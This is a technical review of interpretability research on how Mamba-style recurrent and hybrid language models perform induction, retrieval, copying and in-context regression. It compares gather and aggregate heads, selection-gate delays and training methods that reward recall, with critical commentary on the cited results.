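Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for induction directly in Mamba's recurrent states. They gave the model repeated sequences and measured the cosine similarity between its states at matching positions (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular). The states were very similar, which they interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern. They add that Mamba needs a longer context than a transformer before induction emerges, because its state builds up gradually.

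High similarity is weak evidence, however, because Mamba's states resemble each other anyway. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared 1,000 pairs of states from a pretrained Mamba with 130 million parameters and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999. High similarity at matching positions is therefore informative only if it clearly exceeds the similarity elsewhere. The measure is also correlational, so it cannot show that the model uses the similarity to copy anything. The claim about longer contexts also fits poorly with the path-patching results, in which a single earlier pair affected the logit of B about as much after 8 tokens as after 128.

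### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Repeating the token that followed an earlier match is a narrow form of retrieval. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studies a broader form in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly using MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A model has to answer each question with a letter from A to D, so it must both know the fact and find the letter that the prompt attaches to it. Recurrent models match transformers on many knowledge tests that score the full text of each answer, but they fall behind on MMLU unless they train much longer.

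Suppose a question asks for the capital of France and the options are A. Rome, B. Paris, C. Oslo and D. Bern, each on its own line. A gather head condenses each option into its last token, the line break, so the line break after "Paris" represents both the letter and the city. In a later layer, an aggregate head looks back from the end of the prompt, puts most of its weight on the line break of the right option, and retrieves what is stored there. Earlier research found such heads in the transformer Chinchilla. Bick and colleagues also looked for them in recurrent models.

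Unrolling a layer's recurrence gives the weight of every past token in the current output. Bick and colleagues treat each set of these weights as a head, although recurrent layers have no attention heads. A Mamba-2 layer has a few dozen heads, each with many channels, while in the original Mamba every channel counts as a separate head.

To locate the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers, they removed layers one by one from the end. Scores on knowledge tests fell steadily, but the MMLU score changed little until they removed layer 17, when it collapsed. They kept the layers up to and including layer 17, about half of the model's parameters. They then removed all heads in the last two remaining layers except one gather head in layer 16 and one aggregate head in layer 17. The pruned model scored 66% on MMLU but averaged only 39% on knowledge tests. Disabling either head reduced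 MMLU accuracy to about 25%, the result of random guessing.

They repeated the procedure with two models without attention. Llamba-8B consists of Mamba-2 layers that its developers trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. Falcon-Mamba-7B uses the original Mamba layer. The table gives MMLU accuracy with only the listed heads left in the two critical layers:

| Pruned model | Gather and aggregate heads | Both kept | Gather heads removed | Aggregate heads removed | Both removed |
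|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 and 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 and 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 and 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Llama keeps 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head. Llamba needs two to keep 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needs four to keep 86%. Bick and colleagues conclude that a single recurrent head can do less than an attention head, so recurrent models have to spread retrieval over several. The counts are only roughly comparable because a "head" in Falcon-Mamba is one of 8,192 channels and much smaller than an attention head. Retrieval is concentrated in Falcon-Mamba too, since four channels are enough to keep most of the score.

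Bick and colleagues write that removing either kind of head collapses accuracy to near-random in all three models, but the table supports this only for Llama. Llamba and Falcon-Mamba still score 36% to 42% with one kind removed. If the aggregate heads could read only what the gather heads had collected, losing either kind should be as bad as losing both. The recurrent models apparently have partial substitutes in their earlier layers.

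The unpruned Llama also has substitutes for its gather and aggregate heads. When it had to look up a number in a list of 20 word–number pairs, the intact model was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. A head that is important in the full model can therefore become decisive in the pruned one, because the researchers have removed its neighbours.

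To see how much the full models rely on such heads, Bick and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on this lookup task and removed the most important ones. These are the accuracies before and after removing 30 heads. Zamba2-7B is a hybrid, in which they removed only attention heads:

| Model | MMLU | Extracting facts from web pages | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1% → 38.7% | 90.8% → 74.0% | 68.5% → 64.4% |
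| Llamba-8B | 60.7% → 58.1% | 20.0% → 18.1% | 69.1% → 68.2% |
| Zamba2-7B | 65.1% → 54.0% | 91.7% → 43.7% | 70.6% → 67.3% |

In Llama and Zamba2, removing the heads lowers accuracy much more on tasks that require retrieval than on knowledge tests. The drop also depends on the task format. Removing the same 30 heads lowered Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions from 84.3% to 53.6% in a conversational format, but only from 54.9% to 47.9% in the ordinary format, which scores the answer texts.

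Removing heads hardly changes Llamba's MMLU score. Bick and colleagues attribute this to overlap between many weak heads, which is plausible, but the pattern is less uniform than they suggest. Removing ten heads from the smaller Llamba-3B lowered its MMLU score by ten percentage points, and removing 30 from Llamba-8B raised its perplexity by 82% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

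The method of ranking heads may also make retrieval seem to depend on fewer heads than it does. Bick and colleagues ended the lookup prompt without a space, which forces the model to continue with an unnatural sequence of tokens. The effect of single heads was visible with 20 to 30 pairs using this prompt, but only with much longer lists when the prompt ended with a space. They suspect that slight changes in format affect how widely the model spreads retrieval across heads.

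### Why the recurrent patterns are smoother

In Llama, both kinds of head have sharp patterns, with high weight on the relevant tokens and low weight right next to them. Bick and colleagues found smoother patterns in the recurrent models. Gather heads also picked up tokens outside the option, and aggregate heads weighted the tokens around each line break as well as the line break itself.

The equations suggest why a recurrent layer has difficulty separating neighbouring tokens. In Mamba, the weight on token i at position t is Cₜ(Aₜ ⋯ Aᵢ₊₁)Bᵢ. For two neighbouring tokens, the products of decay terms differ by a single factor, and the convolution's overlapping windows make the keys similar. Softmax attention would still separate the two by exponentiating their scores, but a recurrent layer uses the raw scores. The selection gate can increase the contrast by writing the line break strongly and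 its neighbours weakly, but it must open at the right token before the model reaches the end of the prompt.

How much the smoothness reduces accuracy is less clear. In one test, Bick and colleagues restricted the remaining heads of the pruned models to the ideal pattern. Gather heads could combine tokens only within an option, and aggregate heads could read only the options' last tokens. They report that the restricted models were as accurate as the unrestricted ones, which is good evidence that the heads gather and aggregate as their names suggest. But if stray weight on other tokens were the recurrent models' main weakness, blocking it should have improved their scores. A recurrent aggregate head may also distribute its weight poorly among the line breaks that end the options, which the restriction doesn't correct.

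Another experiment supports the view that aggregation is the difficult step. Bick and colleagues built a different version of Llamba by training each Mamba-2 layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer. This model scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67% for Llama. They then put Llama's layers back one at a time. Most replacements had little effect on the MMLU score or lowered it, but replacing layer 17 raised it to 50%. Replacing only the aggregate head from the pruning experiment raised it to 44%, and adding a second head from the same layer was enough to match the gain from replacing the whole layer.

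These numbers show which part of Llama is hardest to copy layer by layer. The regular Llamba-8B, whose developers also trained its layers together, reaches about 60% without any attention, so they do not set a limit on what recurrent layers can achieve.

### One mechanism or several

Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and recurrent models converge on the same retrieval mechanism. Aryaman Arora and colleagues had found that their small attention models stored the link between key and value at the value token and used it one layer later, while Mamba retrieved the value within a single layer. Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to the setup, since those small models had at most three layers and were trained only on synthetic tasks, while their own were trained on text and tested on natural benchmarks.

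The size and training of the models cannot be the whole explanation, because the circuit in Wang and colleagues' pretrained Mamba also performs induction within a single layer. The tasks also differ. In A B … A, the two tokens to be linked are adjacent, so a convolution can link them. A multiple-choice option may be a dozen tokens long, so a convolution over four tokens cannot condense it, and an earlier layer has to do so with its recurrent state. A pretrained model can contain both circuits and use whichever fits the text. Results from the small Mambas on associative treecall also suggest that the task matters, because without a convolution they divided the work between two layers when related tokens could be far apart.

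The evidence for convergence also comes from fewer independent models than it seems to. Llamba was distilled from Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, 16 and 17. Llamba shows that recurrent layers can take over the mechanism, but not that they would develop it on their own. The case that they would depends on Falcon-Mamba, where the heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64. Results from Falcon-Mamba support a shared division of labour between condensing a segment and selecting among segments, but the models differ in which components do this, how sharp the components' patterns are and how much each model depends on them.

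### Division of labour in hybrid models

Several developers have released hybrid models, including Google (RecurrentGemma), AI21 Labs (Jamba), Zyphra (Zamba2), Nvidia (Nemotron-H) and Alibaba (Qwen3.5). If recurrent layers are weak mainly at aggregation, a few attention layers should make up for most of their disadvantage.

Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer and reuses two sets of attention weights at several depths. Bick and colleagues picked nine of its attention heads that were important for MMLU and blocked their attention from the last position of the prompt, where aggregation takes place, to earlier positions. They left everything else unchanged, including all recurrent layers. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the knowledge score remained at 70%. The hybrid had thus learned to aggregate mainly through attention. The experiment did not interfere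 with the gathering step, so where the model gathers is still an open question.

In the models they examined, the gather and aggregate heads were near the middle of the network, so they suggest placing attention there when training a hybrid from scratch. For hybrids made from an existing transformer, they recommend keeping attention in the layers with strong aggregate heads and converting the rest. The layer-replacement experiment supports the second suggestion, but they did not train hybrids to test the first.

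Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed all attention from two sizes of RecurrentGemma and a Jamba model. The models' accuracy at finding a specific item in a long text was then 0%, and better prompts did not help. With only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval was still nearly perfect and the models kept 84% of their MMLU performance. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in these hybrids depends exclusively on attention.

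*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that disabling attention in Qwen3.5 raised the loss on retrieval questions by 5.3, more than disabling the recurrent layers did. For ordinary language modelling, disabling the recurrent layers did more damage, raising the loss by 1.3. The recurrent layers seem to contribute more when a prediction depends on the overall meaning of the context than when it depends on one detail.

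Even for retrieval, "exclusively" is too strong. A score of 0% without attention shows that attention is necessary, but other components may be necessary too. The score also does not show that recurrent layers cannot retrieve, because models such as Falcon-Mamba retrieve without any attention. Training puts little pressure on a hybrid's recurrent layers to learn a task that attention already performs well.

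*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) identifies two ways that recurrent layers help retrieval succeed in hybrids. Early linear attention layers re-encode each token's identity in a general way. Linear attention layers also compute the query that softmax attention uses to search the context. Attention heads cannot find the right token with a poor query, so removing or simplifying the recurrent layers can break retrieval even if the attention layers are unchanged.

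Recurrent layers can also retrieve facts themselves. *The Key Handoff* (2026) studied four hybrids in which two to eight recurrent layers come after the last attention layer. These final layers keep their own memory of the prompt. When the researchers replaced it with a memory that contained a different fact, the answer matching the new fact became more likely in all four models. To test whether the replacement memory had carried over an answer already computed for the other prompt, the researchers also installed a memory that differed only in the question asked when the model formed it. The answer to that question became no more likely in three of the models and slightly more likely in the fourth. The layers were therefore looking up the fact. Normally, though, attention has already made the right answer much more likely than the alternatives before these layers run, so they can change its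 probability without deciding the outcome.

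## Why retrieval fails when the state has room to spare

A recurrent model needs far less memory when a question comes before a document than after it. Recurrent language models retrieve worse than transformers in both cases, so state size cannot fully explain the gap. Two studies from 2026 investigate other possible causes, one in the selection gates of pretrained Mambas and the other in the text used to train recurrent models.

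### Changing the order of the prompt

In *Just read twice*, Simran Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of order by giving models two sets of numbers and asking for the number they share. A recurrent model must store the first set to compare it with the second, so the memory it needs grows with the size of the first set. Small models with the Based architecture were more accurate when the shorter set came first, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller states.

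Their remedy was to include the document and the question twice, so that on the second reading the model has already seen the question and can select what to keep. This raised accuracy on six retrieval tasks by 11.0 percentage points, averaged over 16 pretrained models. The paper calls all 16 recurrent, but two are transformers, which gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. The other 14 gained 11.3 points on average. Since transformers keep every token, most of the gain probably has little to do with memory. In any model that reads from left to right, the representation of a document can reflect the question only if the question came earlier.

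Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, tested models of 8 billion parameters on looking up numbers in a phone book. Their transformer found the right number almost every time in lists up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. The Mamba and Mamba-2 models did worse even when the prompt named the person before the list, which should have let them catch up if memory were the only obstacle.

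### One extra word

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied this failure in two Mamba-2 models: an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for code. In each prompt, they gave the model a person's name, asked it to memorise that person's number, listed up to 200 entries (500 for Codestral-Mamba) and then asked for the number.

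Storage should not be a problem here. A phone number of ten random digits contains about 33 bits, and the state of a single layer in these models has more than a million entries. The whole list would probably fit too. Its 200 phone numbers contain 2,000 digits, and such a layer would have room for about 35,000 at the ratio Lindqvist and Orvieto measured for copying, one token per 30 entries of state. They measured that ratio on other recurrent layers, so this estimate is rough.

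Accuracy nevertheless fell gradually as the list grew. Yarden and colleagues then put the word "target" in front of the wanted entry and changed nothing else. On long lists, this more than doubled the Nvidia model's accuracy, and it helped Codestral-Mamba too. Accuracy still fell with length, but much less steeply. The model has to store the same ten digits with or without the added word, so a lack of room doesn't explain the difference.

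To find out whether the flag helps the model store the answer or read it out, they replaced the phone numbers with professions from a list of 20. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to identify the right profession from each layer's recurrent state after the model had processed the entry. With the flag, the probes succeeded in earlier layers and were more accurate, so the flag affected what the layers stored.

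Interchange interventions linked the difference to the selection gates, which control how strongly a layer writes each token to its state. Yarden and colleagues ran each prompt with and without the flag, then copied the gate values at the ten target digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one. This raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and copying in the other direction reduced it to the unflagged level. Almost all of the flag's benefit therefore seems to depend on how strongly the layers write those ten digits.

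Multiplying the existing gates at those tokens by a constant had an even larger effect. Large factors gave nearly perfect accuracy, and factors below one could reduce it almost to zero. This helps diagnose the failure but doesn't offer a remedy, because the researchers had to know where the answer was. A very large gate value also clears most of the older contents of the state, leaving little to interfere with the ten digits. This helps when a task needs one number but would be harmful if it needed several. The copied gates are better evidence of what the model could do, since it had produced them itself on a nearly identical prompt.

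### Why the gates open too late

A layer computes its gate from the representation of the current token alone, so the gate can favour a digit only if that representation already indicates that the digit belongs to the requested person. This takes several layers, because the model has to carry the requested name through the list, match it with a name in an entry and pass the result on to the digits that follow. With the word "target", the model doesn't need to compare entries with the distant request.

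Yarden and colleagues measured the delay with probes on the last digit of every entry. With the flag, a linear probe could separate the wanted entry from the others after one or two layers, whereas without it the probe's performance levelled off only after nearly ten. In both versions, the gates lagged behind the representations. They began to reflect an entry's relevance at about the layer where it first appeared in the representations, then reflected it more clearly over roughly ten further layers.

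To find out which layers the delay affected, they copied the flagged gate values into the first layer, then into the first two, and so on through the network. Most of the improvement came from early and middle layers. In some of these, the representation already marked the digit as relevant, but the gates did not yet reflect this. Replacing the digits' entire representations, which also changes the keys and queries, gave a very similar pattern, so poorly set gates seem to be the main problem.

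The slow recognition of a relevant digit is at least partly due to architecture, because the gate has no direct access to the request. Architecture is a weaker explanation for the additional lag of the gates. Apart from a final function that keeps it positive, the gate is a linear function of the token's representation, so where a linear probe can detect relevance, a gate with different weights could in principle respond to it. Training apparently did not produce those weights, although the signal may be too weak for a gate that serves many purposes, even if a dedicated probe can detect it. Yarden and colleagues leave open how much of the problem is due to architecture and how much to training.

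*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) offers a possible reason why training might not produce selective gates. Mamba-2 learned to forget only when its training texts were longer than its state could hold, and the required length grew in proportion to the state size. When a model can store all of its training context, training puts little pressure on it to be selective. A large state could therefore make a model less likely to learn the selectivity it needs to use that state well, unless the training texts are long enough.

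However, the comparison with transformers is not quite even, because the prompt repeats the request after the list. A transformer can ignore the first request and search the stored tokens at the end, so its success does not show that it recognises the relevant entry while reading.

### How little ordinary text rewards retrieval

Lindqvist and Orvieto examined the gap in natural text. They trained language models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages, with a context of 4,096 tokens. One model used softmax attention, and the others used DeltaNet, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention in otherwise similar layers. From about 16 million held-out tokens, they singled out the ones that complete a rare token pair seen earlier in the same context, as Simran Arora and colleagues had done in *Zoology*.

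These tokens made up 1.7% of the text, against 6.4% in *Zoology*. Part of the difference comes from the choice of texts and the way of dividing them into tokens. On the repeated pairs, the recurrent models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the softmax model's, while on all other tokens the difference was close to zero. The researchers also tracked second mentions of rare single tokens and checked whether the preceding token was the same as at the first mention:

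| Tokens | Loss with softmax attention | Difference for the recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| All except repeated rare pairs | 2.39 | −0.02 to +0.04 |
| Repeated rare pair, less than 512 tokens back | 0.77 | +0.07 to +0.15 |
| Repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | 1.45 | +0.33 to +0.56 |
| Rare token again, 512 or more back, different preceding token | 5.36 | +0.02 to +0.20 |
| Rare token again, 512 or more back, same preceding token | 2.41 | +0.52 to +0.85 |

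The gap grows with distance and is largest when the preceding token gives an exact cue, the situation an induction head exploits. A difference of 0.85 nats means the softmax model gave the correct token about 2.3 times as much probability, on a geometric average.

Tokens that complete a repeated rare pair are so uncommon that they hardly affect the average loss. If DeltaNet matched the softmax model on all of them, its loss over the whole text would fall by only 0.003 nats, about 7% of the total gap between the two models. In *Zoology*, these tokens accounted for 82% of the gap for gated convolutions. Much of the remaining gap for newer recurrent models therefore comes from other tokens, and next-token training provides little direct pressure to improve retrieval further.

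Common benchmarks can hide the weakness too. The recurrent models did much worse than the softmax model at extracting facts from documents but about as well at answering questions about a passage. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspected that the questions lacked a cue that matched the passage. They replaced each question with the four words just before the answer in the document, such as "Goblin King (played by" when the answer was David Bowie.

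They also replaced the answers in the documents with random words, so that the models could not answer from knowledge in their weights. On TriviaQA, the softmax model gave the replacement 16.4% of the time with the original question and 73.8% with the four-word cue. Kimi Delta Attention gave it 14.4% and 60.3% of the time. The difference between the models is small with the original question because neither follows the edited document very often. With the cue, both follow it more often and the softmax model's lead grows.

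### Copying before and after practice

A second test used pretrained models to copy natural text. Each model read a passage and then predicted it again token by token, always receiving the correct previous tokens, so it could guess some of the text even without having read the passage first. With a passage of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, roughly what it scored without reading the passage first.

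Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models to copy passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. With the same state size, DeltaNet now copied 99.8% of the tokens at a length of 4,096, while the softmax model copied perfectly. The softmax model dropped to 3% at 8,192 tokens, apparently because its encoding of positions did not carry over to passages longer than those in training. DeltaNet declined more gradually, to 62% at 16,384 tokens. After further training on longer passages, DeltaNet copied 98% of the tokens at 16,384 and 77% at 32,768.

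A shortage of memory therefore did not cause the original failure. As in the single-layer experiments, a recurrent model could retain thousands of tokens once training required it. But that training also reduced its accuracy at predicting text when no earlier copy was available, from 49.4% to 22.4%. The experiment shows that the architecture can copy long passages, but not that one model can do so while remaining equally good at ordinary prediction.

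### Training that rewards retrieval

Blouir, Smith and colleagues had already proposed changing the training instead of the architecture in *Birdie* (2024). They argued that a model can predict most tokens from the words nearby, and that developers often remove repeated passages from the training data. They trained Hawk, a recurrent model with 1.4 billion parameters, on a changing mixture of tasks that included copying text, finding a span between two given phrases and restoring text with missing or shuffled parts. Half of the layers could also read the prompt in both directions.

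After brief fine-tuning on phone books, the version of Hawk trained only on next-token prediction performed poorly even when it had to find just one number in a list of 750 to 800 entries. The version trained with Birdie found a single number every time, although its accuracy fell as it had to find more, up to 32. The two versions performed similarly on 21 general benchmarks.

It is hard to tell how much of Birdie's benefit comes from its training tasks and how much from reading in both directions. On SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, Hawk's responses contained the right answer 16.6% of the time after ordinary training and 55.8% after the full Birdie procedure. With Birdie but without reading in both directions, the figure was 27.2%. A transformer also improved with Birdie, from 63.6% to 76.1%. Blouir and colleagues tried adding their method in a second stage of pretraining,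 but without success.

Lindqvist and Orvieto kept next-token prediction but changed what it rewarded. Their first method copies passages averaging 64 tokens to later sentence boundaries in the same context, so the model must find the earlier passage to predict the copied words accurately. With a target of 10% copied text, the share of tokens that complete a repeated rare pair rises from 1.7% to 2.86%.

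The other method gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts better with a long context. For each token, the researchers compared the logarithm of its probability given the full context with the value given a window of at most 512 tokens. If Δᵢ is the gain from the full context, the token's weight in the loss is

wᵢ = min(exp(Δᵢ), 5) if Δᵢ > 1, and wᵢ = 1 otherwise.

This Δᵢ is unrelated to Mamba's selection gate. A token with a gain of 1.2 nats gets a weight of about 3.3, while one with a gain of 0.8 keeps a weight of 1. The method applies only where the short window contains at least 128 tokens, and it divides the total loss by the sum of the weights. It cannot increase the weight of a token that would benefit from a distant cue if the model does not yet use that cue. This may be why it works well when combined with repeated sentences.

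They introduced both methods in the last 20% of training, without changing the total number of training tokens. Averaged over the four recurrent models, the accuracy of extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points and that of answering questions by 5.2. The table gives the results for Kimi Delta Attention and softmax attention, with perplexity averaged over two language-modelling tests:

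| Model and training | Extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| With repeated sentences | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| With extra weight | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| With both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| With both throughout training | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| With both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

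Using the methods from the start brought Kimi Delta Attention close to the standard softmax model on extraction and raised perplexity about as much as using them only at the end. In a smaller model with 62 million parameters, repeating sentences throughout training also improved recall far more than repeating them only late in training, with no greater increase in loss. However, when the target was raised to 58% copied text in the last part of training, the larger model's recall was slightly worse than at 22%, and the harm to its general language modelling was considerably greater.

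The rise in average loss helps explain why ordinary training does not produce the same improvement in recall. With both methods in the last part of training, Kimi Delta Attention's loss on distant repeated pairs fell by 0.48 nats, but its average loss over all tokens rose by 0.054 nats. These pairs make up only 0.3% of the text, so their improvement lowers the average loss by only about 0.001 nats. The ordinary objective therefore favours the model with worse recall.

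### Finding a token without producing the answer

The improvements were less reliable in needle-in-a-haystack tests, where the model must find a number, code or pair of words hidden in a long text. Repeated sentences helped when the prompt reproduced the exact words before the needle. With 4,096 tokens of context, Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy on word pairs rose from 17% to 75% in this format. But when the prompt asked the ordinary question about a number hidden in natural text, the method raised Kimi Delta Attention's accuracy only from 55% to 58% and lowered accuracy for the other three models, including a drop from 30% to 7% for gated linear attention.

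After training with both methods from the start, Kimi Delta Attention found the hidden number 99% of the time in 2,000 tokens, 40% in 4,000 and 97% in 8,000, so longer distances alone do not explain the failures. At 4,000 tokens, it still predicted 95% of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier digits as it answered. The information was evidently available, but the model did not reliably start or complete the answer on its own.

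The prompt's wording could also reverse the effect of the training. For Gated DeltaNet, using both methods together reduced accuracy on the hidden number from 72% to 4% when the question ended in a colon, but raised it from 62% to 88% when the prompt contained the exact words that preceded the number. Most of these comparisons use one training run each, so small differences mean little, but reversals this large show that better recall of individual tokens doesn't guarantee better answers.

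### Capacity, architecture and training incentive

A recurrent model's fixed state limits how much it can remember, but the phone-book and copying experiments show that current models can fail well below that limit. A layer's capacity is also a poor guide to a language model's recall. Kimi Delta Attention copied the fewest random tokens in the large single-layer test, but it had the smallest deficit on distant repetitions among the recurrent language models.

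Architecture matters separately from capacity, since a softmax model learned to copy but DeltaNet did not when both were trained on the same text with the same objective. Two possible reasons are that recurrent layers have smoother weights and that their gates depend on a single token's representation. *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models* adds a third, which is that Mamba's learned decay values collapse into a narrow range, so the model cannot keep some information for a long time while quickly discarding the rest. The paper proposes fixing one dimension of the state so that it never decays and another so that it keeps nothing from earlier tokens. In associative recall tests, this considerably improved retrieval over long contexts.

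A stronger training incentive improves recall without altering any of these features, but it does not remove the difference between architectures. With both of Lindqvist and Orvieto's methods, all four recurrent models had a lower loss on distant repeated pairs than the softmax model with standard training. But the same methods also lowered the softmax model's loss by 0.37 nats. When all the models are trained the same way, the recurrent models' deficit is 0.33 to 0.56 nats with standard training and 0.22 to 0.34 nats with both methods, a reduction of 30% to 40%. Measuring when the gates respond to relevance in a Mamba trained with these methods would show whether the stronger incentive also corrects the delay that Yarden and colleagues found.

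## Learning regressions and Markov chains from context

In regression tasks, unlike recall and copying, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. It lists inputs x₁, x₂, … with their outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where the vector w is new in every prompt, and the model must predict the output for another input. The new input equals none of the earlier ones, so the model can't just find a match and copy its output. According to a well-known theory, the model fits w to the examples by gradient descent during the forward pass (the ordinary computation from prompt to prediction). Researchers developed the theory for transformers, but its simplest version describes a recurrent layer equally well.

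### One gradient step

Gradient descent starts from a guess for w and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

and its gradient is −Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ. At w = 0 this is −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so one step of size η leads to the estimate η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Linear attention computes the same sum if the earlier inputs are the keys, their outputs are the values and the new input is the query. Its recurrent state is then the estimate of w, apart from the step size. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that a single linear attention layer minimizes its loss on regression by taking one such step, with a learned rescaling.

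Online gradient descent takes a separate step for each example, using only the error on that example:

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + βₜ (yₜ − wₜ₋₁·xₜ) xₜ

This is the delta rule with xₜ as the key and yₜ as the value.

Suppose w is (2, −1). The prompt contains the input (1, 0) with output 2, the input (1, 1) with output 1, and the query (0, 1), for which the correct output is −1. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). With a step size of ½, the estimate is (1.5, 0.5) and the prediction is 0.5, which has the wrong sign, as it would with any positive step size.

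For the delta rule, let βₜ be one divided by the squared length of the input. The first example moves the estimate to (2, 0). This estimate predicts 2 for the second input, which is 1 too high, so the rule subtracts ½ × (1, 1) to get (1.5, −0.5).

| Method | Estimate of w | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One step on both examples | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Delta rule | (1.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |
| Delta rule, examples in reverse order | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 |
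| Delta rule, two passes | (1.75, −0.75) | −0.75 |
| Exact solution | (2, −1) | −1 |

The two inputs overlap, which causes the same interference as overlapping keys do in recall. Further passes of the delta rule approach the exact solution. A recurrent layer reads the prompt only once, so later layers would have to make any further passes.

### What a trained Mamba layer computes

These identities show what a layer could do with suitable weights. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Trained Mamba Emulates Online Gradient Descent in In-Context Linear Regression* that training a Mamba layer from random initial weights leads to a similar solution. Their layer has no convolution, output gate or feed-forward part. Each token contains an input and its output, so the layer doesn't have to link the two. The inputs and w are random vectors with d normally distributed entries.

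Training changes only the weights that compute the keys and queries. The selection gate is fixed at a value that halves an example's weight over a prompt of N examples. The proof also assumes a small learning rate, a number of examples at least proportional to d, and a state vector whose size grows at least as d², up to logarithmic factors.

Let hₜ be the part of the state that the query reads, and c a constant that depends on d and N. The trained layer updates it by

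hₜ = αhₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)c yₜxₜ, with α = 2^(−1/N)

The expected loss, which is half the squared error, is at most 3d(d + 1)/(2N). This bound falls in proportion to 1/N, as in earlier results for transformers. For d = 4 and N = 50, the bound is 0.6, while always predicting 0 would give a loss of 2. In simulations with these values, the state gradually aligned with w as the layer processed more examples.

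Jiang and colleagues call the update a variant of online gradient descent and contrast it with the transformer's single step on all examples. But it lacks the error term of the delta rule. The update is equivalent to adding (1 − α)(c yₜxₜ − hₜ₋₁) to the old state, which subtracts the old state itself instead of its prediction for the current input. The layer therefore keeps a fading average of yₜxₜ, regardless of whether it already predicts yₜ. In the example above, its answer would also have the wrong sign, because any sum of (2, 0) and (1, 1) with positive weights has a positive second entry. The solution is linear attention with a constant forget gate, which is closer to the single step than to the delta rule.

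The paper also argues that S4, an earlier state-space model whose keys and queries do not depend on the input, cannot learn in context. This is true of a single linear layer, since the prediction requires products of yᵢ, xᵢ and x, and a fixed linear filter cannot multiply its inputs. But this reasoning doesn't extend to deeper S4 models, because they have nonlinear functions between their recurrent layers.

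### Deeper models do better than one step

Experiments with deeper models predate this theory. In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) trained thirteen architectures from scratch: three older recurrent networks, two convolutional networks, two transformers and six newer alternatives, including S4 and Mamba. The tasks included associative recall, linear regression and classification of points into clusters. They trained each architecture 243 times, varying the learning rate, depth, random seed and task difficulty, and trained the smaller ones another 81 times at about 500,000 parameters. Training prompts had up to 31 examples before the query, but test prompts had up to 1,023.

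The table shows part of the results for the hardest versions of recall and regression. The regression columns give the mean squared error of the best run. Always answering 0 would give an error of about 20. RetNet is a form of linear attention with a fixed decay rate.

| Model | Recall, best run | Recall, average run | Regression, 31 examples | Regression, 127 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 40% | 11% | 8.08 | 6.28 |
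| LSTM | 74% | 16% | 4.39 | 2.25 |
| GRU | 71% | 24% | 4.94 | 1.61 |
| S4 | 64% | 48% | 5.23 | 121.33 |
| RetNet | 79% | 80% | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| Mamba | 80% | 80% | 0.03 | 26.73 |
| Llama 2 (transformer) | 80% | 80% | 0.01 | 18.69 |

The practical limit for recall was about 80%, because the queried key had not always appeared before. All thirteen architectures learned the easier versions to some degree, which shows that in-context learning does not require attention. The difference between the best and the average LSTM suggests that older networks can learn recall but rarely do.

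The regression errors also show that a single gradient step can't fully explain the results. For inputs like these, the best possible step of the form c Σ yᵢxᵢ leaves an average squared error of d(d + 1)/(N + d + 1), which is 8.1 for 20 dimensions and 31 examples, while Mamba's error was 0.03. Models with several layers must therefore use a better method, which for RetNet and Mamba could include repeated gradient steps across layers.

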